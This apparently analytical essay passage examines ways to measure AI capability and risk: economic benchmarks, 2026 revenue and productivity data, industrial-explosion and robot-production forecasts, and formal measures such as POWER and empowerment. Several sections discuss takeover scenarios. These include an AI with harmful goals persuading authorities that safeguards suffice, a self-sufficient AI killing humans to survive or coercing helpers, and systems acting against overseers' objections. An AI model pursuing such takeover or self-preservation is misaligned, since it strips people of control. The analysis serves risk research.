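A forecasting report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defines AGI more specifically, as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of the research, adds an earlier milestone of 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. Fixing the year matters because automation makes tasks cheaper. If AI took over all translation, spending on translation might fall almost to nothing, and translation would hardly count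 toward the 20% if it were weighted at the new prices.

Another definition of AGI uses profit. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a price war could delay the point at which systems count as AGI by reducing profits, even if their capabilities stayed the same.

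Definitions of "transformative AI" usually refer to economic growth. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, quotes Ajeya Cotra's definition of it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever doing so was profitable. If normal growth is 3% a year, the threshold is 30%, and the economy would double in under three years instead of 23. A system could meet this definition without being used, so growth statistics alone can't show whether anyone has built one.

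Growth figures also depend on the prices statisticians use. Suppose a town buys 100 haircuts and 100 translations a year at $20 each. AI then cuts the price of a translation to 10 cents, and the town buys 10,000 of them. Output has grown about fiftyfold at the old prices, but only by about half at the new ones. Neither figure is simply wrong, and statisticians have ways to compromise between them.

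### Tests that price real work

Some benchmarks use tasks from real jobs to estimate the share of work AI could do. SWE-Lancer, which Samuel Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in February 2025, contains more than 1,400 freelance software jobs worth $1 million in total. A model "earns" the fee for each job it completes. Fees run from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature, so the largest job counts as much as 640 of the smallest. These weights come from market prices, so the designers didn't have to invent them. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $400,000.

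GDPval covers a much wider range of work. Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in September 2025, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI had reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, and newer models have presumably scored higher.

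The Remote Labor Index found much weaker AI performance than GDPval did. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published it in October 2025, about a month after GDPval. They collected 240 complete freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation and game design. The projects had taken people about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is a poor guide to what they can do today.

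The gap between the two results still helps show how tasks differ from projects. GDPval gives the model clear instructions and the files it needs, and a typical task takes an expert about a day. A freelance project has more parts, and one bad part can ruin it. If a project has ten parts and a model gets each right 70% of the time, it will complete the whole project correctly less than 3% of the time, assuming the failures are independent. AI could therefore be able to do most paid tasks without being able to complete most paid projects. In Epoch's more recent test on its own work, no model met the standard for an employee, which suggests that the distinction still matters.

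### Revenue, productivity and profit in 2026

Three figures from 2026 look hard to reconcile. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Yet US output per hour in the third quarter was only 2.1% higher than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. And in a McKinsey survey, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their profits (Estrada, 2026, *The companies getting the most from AI*).

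All three can be true, partly because the world economy is enormous. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts AI revenue at around a thousandth of world output. Customers presumably get more value from AI than they pay for, but even ten times that revenue would be only about 1% of world output.

Usage figures support the same conclusion. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If it cut the time for those tasks by a quarter, which is only a guess, output per hour would rise by about 1.4%. That one-time gain would be spread over the years in which people adopted the tools, and productivity growth often varies by that much for other reasons. Productivity growth can look much higher over a shorter period. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the growth from one quarter to the next at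 an annual rate, and it would be a mistake to credit AI with the difference between that rate and longer-term growth.

Productivity gains may not raise profits. ZDNet Korea's *AI로 일 빨라졌다" 80%…"AI가 이익에 기여" 37%뿐* (2026) reports that eight in ten people who used AI in the McKinsey survey said it had made them more productive, while the share who said it had contributed to company profits was the same as a year earlier. A worker who finishes early may not take on more work. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition can pass the savings on to customers. The billions that AI companies earn are also an expense for the firms that pay them.

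Some of the benefit is also hard to measure. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 32% of survey respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with AI coding tools. The supplier loses a sale, and national accounts generally value the in-house replacement at what it cost to make. Replacing an expensive program with a cheaper one that does the same job can therefore appear as a fall in output.

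### What revenue says about a model

Revenue depends on accounting methods, even though it looks like the most solid of these numbers. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Both methods follow the accounting rules. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, this difference explains why news outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion in September when its own method gave $50 billion.

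Annualised revenue is also a projection of recent sales over a full year, and it doesn't subtract costs. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

The larger problem is that revenue can grow because models improve or because more people use them. You and Bye expect that if AI progress stopped tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people adopted existing models. Revenue can also stay flat while models improve. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), but that is weak evidence that its models had stopped improving.

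Economic output can also exaggerate differences in capability, because being slightly better than a rival can win most of the customers. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis observes that the footballer Zinedine Zidane didn't run ten times faster than an ordinary professional, though the best players earn many times more than the rest. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July, but hardly anyone would say that its models became seven times as capable in those seven months.

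Still, revenue sometimes reflects a change that skill tests don't show, because an improvement that looks ordinary on a test can make a product worth buying. You and Bye suggest that sales accelerated because coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Lewis thinks that such agents have transformed software engineering, yet time horizons stayed on their existing trend.

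### The bottleneck calculation

Even extremely skilled AI could have a limited effect on output if some work stays slow. Suppose 90% of working time is spent on tasks that AI makes 100 times faster, and the other 10% doesn't change. A job that took 100 hours now takes 0.9 hours for the fast part and 10 hours for the slow part, or 10.9 hours in all. The same workforce can then produce about nine times as much (100/10.9).

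In general, if AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, output rises by a factor of:

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole machine. It gives these increases in output:

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
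| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

The calculation assumes that workers can move to the slow tasks, which would take up 92% of their time in the example. If they can't, the slow tasks keep output from rising. It also assumes that every product needs fast and slow work in fixed proportions. If customers can switch to products that need less slow work, output rises further. For instance, if customers always spend the same share of their money on each kind of work, output rises by a factor of 100^0.9, or about 63.

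Lewis lists the Baumol and Jevons effects among the reasons why economic figures are hard to interpret. In the Baumol effect, spending shifts towards work that hasn't become more productive, such as nursing or live music, so progress in AI doesn't show up in the growth figures. In the Jevons effect, something becomes cheaper and people use so much more of it that total spending on it rises, which can make AI revenue grow sharply.

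The table also shows that output can rise very little even when AI improves a lot. When AI handles 90% of the work, going from 100 to 1,000 times faster adds only about 8% to output. Extending the hundredfold speed-up from 90% of the work to 99% multiplies output by more than five. Growth could therefore look stalled while models improved enormously, and then jump when they learned a few remaining tasks. This makes growth a poor early warning, since models could easily gain a dangerous skill while it looked stalled.

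The other economic measures have different limits. The share of work a system could do can't exceed 100%, even if its skill keeps improving. Revenue can keep growing for longer. You and Bye calculate that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it means that either the tripling stops within six years or the economy changes drastically.

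Even a ninefold rise in output might not count as transformative. Spread over ten years, it adds about 25% a year to normal growth, which falls just short of Cotra's threshold. Over five years, it would easily exceed the threshold. Whether AI counts as transformative therefore depends on how quickly people rebuild their businesses around it as well as on what it can do.

### Could danger come before growth?

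Kokotajlo thinks economic growth is a poor guide to danger from AI because the event that matters for risk is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce that danger. AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different capabilities and follow them after different delays. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that the capabilities are closely linked and the delays are similar.

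AI might give people power over outcomes before it transforms the economy. One reason is cost. To transform the economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a political faction that wanted a brilliant adviser might think a single system was worth a million dollars a day. Transforming the economy also takes time, because companies have to design products and build factories. Taking power can be faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

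Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system with harmful goals could win without conquering anything, by persuading the authorities that existing safeguards were good enough, so that they kept ignoring the people who wanted stronger ones. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI off the market, which would limit its effect on growth figures. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* points out that regulation could have a similar effect if it kept AI from changing housing or medicine.

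Kokotajlo also cites European expansion as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not rise sharply until around 1850. A map of harbour forts would have told an observer in 1700 more about who would dominate the world than any estimate of output.

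Kokotajlo concedes that the argument isn't conclusive and that a point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth, or years later. The argument is a good reply to anyone who treats ordinary growth as proof of safety, but it is much weaker as evidence that danger will come early, and the colonial precedent is only loosely similar to an AI takeover.

Lewis argues that economic figures, despite their faults, measure something people care about. The amount people will pay for an upgraded model shows how much the upgrade is worth to them, though it may not show how much more capable the model is. Everyone understands why it would matter if unemployment doubled, but few people know whether to worry about a score of 300 on Epoch's index. Lewis adds that in most stories where AI transforms the world, it drastically changes the economy along the way.

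The two disagree about that last point, since in Kokotajlo's scenarios the drastic economic effects come too late. Tracking revenue instead of growth removes some of the disagreement. In one of Kokotajlo's own scenarios, highly profitable AI products alarm everyone before the point of no return, even though world growth hasn't accelerated. The events of 2026 fit the first half of that scenario, with revenue more than tripling by August while productivity grew at an ordinary rate. Revenue gives less warning if a developer keeps its best model to itself, for example to speed up its own research.

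### The burglar and the translator

A hypothetical AI system that breaks into computer networks and sells nothing shows where economic measures mislead. It could shut down a hospital, but every economic measure puts it near the bottom. It earns its maker no revenue and does no work that anyone would pay for openly. A measure based on the share of work it could do would give it a low score, because it could do some security testing, which is a tiny part of the economy. World output might even rise slightly, because the repairs that victims pay for count as output.

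The second system translates instruction manuals and earns billions. It has access only to the manuals, and when it makes a mistake, someone assembles a wardrobe incorrectly. If the danger level L in the risk argument were a level of revenue, this system would reach it but the burglar never would.

Revenue can give an AI company more power, so one could defend it as a measure of capability. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computing power, which produces better AI. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The translator's earnings strengthen its maker's position, but the translator remains as harmless as before. A risk argument based on those earnings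 would have to say what the company is going to build with the money.

The burglar is harder to capture with economic measures, though they can still help if they count losses instead of sales. For cyber risk, Lewis recommends specific indicators such as the number of incidents, newly catalogued software flaws and the price of insurance. Insurance premiums should rise when insurers expect more break-ins, even if the burglar earns nothing. Premiums work only for harms that insurers can price and survive, which excludes the catastrophes that the risk argument is about.

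## Control over physical technology

Capability can be measured as control over physical technology, meaning the changes in matter and energy that an AI system, or a population of systems, can cause with the machines it can command. This measure doesn't depend on customers, prices or accounting rules. The burglar scores well on it, while the translator scores almost nothing. The measure is close to what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call power, the ability to modify one's environment.

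### Knowing how, having the plant and keeping it running

"It can build a submarine" may mean that an agent knows how to build one, that it has a shipyard, or that it could keep both the shipyard and itself running without human help. An agent can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting all three. A genius in the Stone Age, in Katja Grace's example, had no industrial facilities. A country that buys a finished nuclear power station has the facility but may have to call the foreign builder whenever something breaks.

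In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things that are hard to write down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

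Today's AI systems are much further along in knowing how physical technology works than in building or maintaining it. For example, a model can explain in detail how a chip factory works, but it can't physically build one.

### Watts, doublings and the range of products

The simplest unit for measuring control over physical technology is the watt, which gives a ratio scale. But counting watts means that wasted power raises the measured level of control. An aluminium smelter can use as much electricity as a city, while a laboratory that could make a dangerous virus might use little more than a restaurant kitchen.

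Another option is to measure what factories produce, in tonnes of steel or robots per year, and how fast that output grows. If output grows continuously at a rate g, it doubles every ln 2/g, so a rate of 0.7 a year means a doubling about every 12 months. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) measures growth in physical output because prices would collapse if machines made everything, including more machines. However, a doubling time doesn't measure the current amount, so a stock of robots could double every month and still number only ten today.

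The range of things an agent can make is probably the most relevant unit for risk and the hardest to quantify. For example, the range alone doesn't rank a system that can make ships but not microchips against one that can make microchips but not ships.

### The industrial explosion

Output could grow very quickly if robots built the factories that build robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, describes how this might happen in stages.

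AI control over physical technology starts without good robots, when AI systems that can do all the thinking direct human workers and tell them how to do their jobs better. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that this could multiply physical output by ten within a few years. The estimate depends on how much workers can improve. David Manheim objected that they had assumed worker quality follows a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than the average, AI that brought everyone closer to their level would raise output by more.

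Robots then take over the physical work too. With today's physical technology and full automation of thinking, Hadshar and Davidson expect the stock of robots and factories to double about once a year. In the final stage, nanotechnology, tiny machines assemble products with atomic precision, and the doubling time falls to days or weeks.

The evidence for such short times comes from biology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours, and a bacterium that doubles in under ten minutes. Hadshar and Davidson treated living things as a rough limit on speed, but a reader questioned this because nobody would take a cheetah's pace as the limit for a machine. A company can also take a loss now to build equipment that pays off later, which evolution can't do. But bacteria only have to make more bacteria. A factory that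 also had to make turbines and excavators would have a much harder job, so the biological figures show that fast copying is possible, but not that useful industry could match it.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill revisit the case for weekly doublings and the natural resources that might limit them. They think the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software.

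### Where the one-year doubling comes from

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tests the robot-factory stage against official statistics. The method goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. If 100 machines make 90 new machines a year while 10 wear out, the stock grows by 80% a year, provided nobody diverts any to other uses. A real economy needs steel, power, motors and thousands of other inputs, so von Neumann's calculation finds the mix of industries that lets them all grow together at the highest rate.

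Binder works out the inputs each industry needs from 2017 US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The model then replaces the workers with robots and computers. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks, so replacing workers adds little to the cost of growth.

Binder's more technical *The AI industrial explosion* gives a growth rate of 0.788 a year, or a doubling every ten or eleven months, if factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency. If factories run at today's usual pace, and robots and computing are ten times as expensive, the doubling time is a little over two years. Poorer metal ores hardly change the result. Oil is more of a problem, because building up four times today's economy would use most of the reserves, and switching to solar or nuclear power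 would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

These are rates for an economy already arranged to grow. Binder expects that, starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. People would also want to consume some of the output, and if they consumed half of it, the economy would double every 20 months.

Chips are the least settled part. One reader of the technical version argued that the most advanced chip factories might be too complex to expand every year, regardless of spending. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital required and that building more capacity could offset longer delays. He conceded, however, that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in the tables.

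The bigger dispute is about Binder's starting assumption, that AI can do nearly all physical work. The arithmetic can't show when that will become true. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a numerical example with a much longer wait, in which AI automates a thinking task after 11.5 years and a physical task after 92. The gap is this long because in the example the physical task needs ten million times as much computing power, and the supply of computing power grows by about 22% a year. If the supply doubled every year instead, the gap would shrink from 80 years to 23. The gap depends just as much on the ten-million figure, which nobody has measured.

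### How much energy is left

If human energy use doubled every year, it would exceed the sunlight reaching Earth in about 13 years. Sunlight arrives at about 1,361 watts per square metre, according to measurements that Greg Kopp and Judith Lean published in 2011. Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight with an area of about 127.5 trillion square metres, so it receives about 174,000 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). The Energy Institute, an industry body, put human energy use in 2023 at 620 exajoules, or an average of about 20 terawatts. Earth therefore receives nearly 9,000 times as much energy as people use, or closer to 6,000 times after subtracting the light it reflects.

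Industry's energy use could double only about 13 times before it needed all the sunlight that reaches Earth. If energy use doubled every year along with output, that would take about 13 years. The Sun emits roughly two billion times more energy than reaches Earth, which allows another 31 doublings for anyone who can build in space.

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed classing civilisations by the energy they use. Type I was close to Earth's level at the time, Type II used the whole output of a star, and Type III used that of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale:

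K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10

Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale rates a civilization by how much power it uses. Type I is 10¹⁶ watts, and humanity, at 2 × 10¹³ watts, scores 0.73. The scale is logarithmic, so going from 0.73 to 1 would take 500 times as much power.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines "technological maturity" as having capabilities that give a civilisation close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. This marks the upper end of what a civilisation can do, but nobody knows where that point is, so it can't serve as the top of a numbered scale.

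Both marks suggest that physical control could keep rising long after scores on any exam had reached their maximum. They don't help much to locate the danger level L, because humanity built enough nuclear weapons to destroy its cities at around 0.7 on Sagan's scale, and starting a pandemic takes almost no energy.

### Robots at the end of 2026

In 2025, factories worldwide operated 5 million industrial robots, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed over 600,000 new ones (International Federation of Robotics, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). China installed 59% of the new robots (Xinhua, *China remains world's largest industrial robot market*, 2026). The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66 employees. South Korea has one for every nine (International Federation of Robotics, 2026).

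Other kinds of robot are growing faster. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate production in 2025 and the doubling time over the previous three years:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
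| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the year so far, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Estimates for the first half of the year disagree. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two worldwide estimates of 19,100 and 22,000, along with a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000.

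Few of these machines do industrial work. Entertainment, research, education and data collection accounted for more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*). Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing for 5%, together about 4,000 robots by Counterpoint's count. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

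A count of robots also overstates what AI controls. Most industrial arms repeat movements that a person programmed in advance, so AI does not direct most of the 5 million today, though it might one day.

### Could AI survive without people?

Cotra proposes a completely self-sufficient AI population as a milestone to track, one that combines knowledge, physical equipment and maintenance. The population includes the chips it runs on, the power stations, and the robots that build and repair them. It is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died. They would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, construct buildings to house them, and repair everything that wore out.

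Reaching this milestone requires deployment as well as skill. An AI system might be able to run a power grid through robots while people still do the work. If those people died, the grid might fail before anyone built the robots. Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage, and expects companies to automate quickly once they can.

In early 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years. Much of the disagreement is about whether robots are limited by their software or their hardware. Cotra suspects the software, in which case better AI could make existing robots useful fairly quickly. Binder agrees, noting that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so the hardware can do skilled work when it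 is controlled well.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have a dense sense of touch and heal when cut, and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth buying. Lee also expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest. The remaining tasks would be scattered across the world, in mines and crawl spaces and up telephone poles. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will learn a broad mix of physical tasks together, much as language models learned to write essays and code.

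Both accept that AI could need fewer people long before it needs none. Cotra guesses that it needs tens of millions today, and would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track that number. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI system could perhaps coerce or recruit enough helpers to do without everyone else.

Self-sufficiency matters most to the argument that an AI system that wanted to survive might kill every human, because it would first have to be able to manage without them. A lack of self-sufficiency wouldn't stop a system that didn't care about its own survival, or people who used AI to make a weapon. Cotra also thinks AI could plausibly take over and stay in control while still relying on human labour.

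### Whose control is it?

If an AI system designs a missile at a defence ministry's request and the ministry's factories build it, one way to divide the credit is to consider what would happen without each party. The missile might take ten years longer if the ministry had to work without the AI, and it would remain a set of drawings if the ministry weren't there to build it.

Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, uses farming to show that the shares needn't add up to 100%. Removing all the machines would probably cut harvests by well over 90%, but removing all the people would cut them by 100%, because the machines need people to operate them. Farming depends almost entirely on both, and neither figure shows who is in charge.

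Control depends more on who could have changed the outcome. If the ministry can check the design, change it or cancel the project, the missile adds to the ministry's physical control, even if no human could have designed it. That is no longer true if officials approve whatever the system proposes because they can no longer judge it, or if the system can use the factories even after they object. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that delegating decisions doesn't by itself disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system.

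The right figure therefore depends on the conduct claim. For misuse, it is what the ministry and the AI can do together. If the concern is an AI system with its own aims, the relevant figure is what the system could do against the ministry's wishes, which today is far less.

### Does the measure move too late?

A response that waits until AI controls a large share of industry may come too late. A system could deceive its overseers, steal money or help make a virus while controlling almost no machinery. Even if AI gains power through industry, its share stays low for most of the period of growth. If robots that build robots accounted for 1% of industrial output and doubled their output every year, they would match today's total output in under seven years, but after three years they would still produce only 8% of it.

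The doubling time would be visible from the start, though, and Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, offer a way to tell when growth has begun to feed itself. They define a production-feedback number:

P = (r/d) × e^(Ka)

r is the number of new robots that each working robot adds per year, d is the fraction of robots that retire each year, and a is the robot population in billions. K accounts for robots becoming more or less productive as their population grows. While there are few robots, the last factor is close to 1. If each robot adds a tenth of a robot a year and a fifth of them retire, P is 0.5, and the population would shrink without human factories. If P is above 1, robots add new robots faster than they retire, so the population grows by itself. P could exceed 1 while people still vastly outnumber robots. Nobody yet has the production data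 to estimate r.

Supply chains may give earlier notice of growth in humanoid production. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that current production of suitable reducers, if all of it went to humanoids, would be enough for about 500,000 a year, some 30 times the output of 2025. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million if reducer output grew aggressively. Gear orders and factory construction would show much of that growth in advance.

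The forecast assumes that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and it leaves out robots that help build robots, so the actual warning time could be shorter. Cotra also takes seriously the possibility that a superintelligent system could direct laboratory work towards making tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These machines would not need gears, so tracking orders for reducers would give no warning of them.

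## Mathematical measures of skill and of power

A count of robots shows which machines a system could use but not how well it would use them, while an exam score measures skill but not access to machines. Researchers have also written formulas for what an agent can do, where an agent is any person or program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Nobody can calculate most of these formulas exactly for a real AI system. They are still useful because writing one requires deciding what to hold fixed, and different choices separate skill from position.

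### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, which includes almost any game, exam or job. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

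The formula adds up the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, μ is an environment and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which never exceeds 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so full reward in an environment with a 3-bit description adds 1/8 to the score, while full reward in a 10-bit environment adds only 1/1,024.

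Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They argue that an intelligent agent follows this principle, so a test of intelligence should reward following it on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for reasonable languages, but ten extra bits of program length would cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

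Specialized systems score badly on this measure. The chess computer Deep Blue would be useless if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Garry Kasparov would still be a strong player. A very simple program that remembers which actions earned rewards would score higher than Deep Blue, because it would learn a little in a great many environments.

The measure also gives no credit for luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who points at twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and hands over each one if the player says yes. An intelligent player soon starts saying yes every time, not knowing that the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who says no to that note survives, but "yes" was still the more intelligent answer.

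The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience and always picks the action with the best expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and no program can calculate K in general, so nobody knows how close the best humans come to the highest score.

### Optimization power

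Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure starts from a single result and works out how small a target the agent hit. As Yudkowsky explains in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), it requires a ranking of outcomes by the agent's own preferences and some way to count them. The formula is:

bits = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a jukebox holds 1,024 songs and a customer gets it to play her favourite. Only one outcome in 1,024 is that good, so she scores 10 bits. If she gets her fourth choice, four outcomes are at least as good, so she scores 8 bits.

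This calculation treats all the songs as equally likely, which may be the wrong comparison. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, adds a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. If the customer's favourite is a current hit that the jukebox plays a quarter of the time by default, she scores only 2 bits. That is 8 bits fewer than before, although she pressed the same button and heard the same song.

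The baseline also determines the maximum score. With 1,024 equally likely songs, the maximum is 10 bits. If each song also came in 1,024 equally likely versions and the customer wanted a particular one, the maximum would be 20 bits. An analyst can therefore raise the maximum by describing the outcomes in finer detail, as long as the agent cares about the details.

A single result is a noisy measure of skill because luck can also produce a high score. Someone who ranked all 1,024 songs and then picked one at random would score 1.4 bits on average, and the winner of a one-in-14-million lottery would score almost 24 bits.

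### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They study simplified worlds made up of a fixed number of states, like squares on a board, with actions that move the agent between them. A goal assigns a reward to each state. POWER, which they write in capitals, is the average reward per step that a perfect player could get from a given state if someone picked the goal at random:

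POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward that the agent could collect from state s using any strategy. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent had no control over it. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

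Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in permanent shutdown can reach only its current state, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two end states and stay there picks the one with the higher reward, and the higher of two draws averages 2/3. With three end states the average is 3/4, and with n it is n/(n + 1).

POWER therefore approaches 1 on this scale as the number of end states grows. Going from 9 end states to 99 raises it only from 0.9 to 0.99, which seems a small increase for 90 more possible outcomes. The increase is small because rewards are assumed to be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If one state in a hundred were worth a million times more than the others, the extra options would matter far more. As with the capability indexes, it is easier to defend a claim about which of two positions has more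 POWER than a claim about how much more it has.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005, and it doesn't involve goals at all. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as the capacity of a communication channel. The agent "sends" by acting and "receives" through its sensors later, and empowerment is the most information that could get through:

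E(s) = max I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action and S′ is what its sensors detect afterwards. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions.

*Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same next state. In a world without chance, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about, so eight possible observations give 3 bits. Unreliable controls reduce it. Two buttons that each light their own lamp give 1 bit, but only about 0.53 bits if the wrong lamp lights one time in ten. Empowerment also can't exceed the information in the actions, so ten presses on a two-button panel give at most 10 bits.

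Turner and colleagues object that the result depends on how many steps ahead one looks. In one of their examples, the answer alternates between odd and even numbers of steps and never settles. Another oddity is that empowerment counts influence only if the agent can observe it, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) makes explicit, so an agent that changed the world without ever finding out would have no empowerment.

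### Separating skill from position

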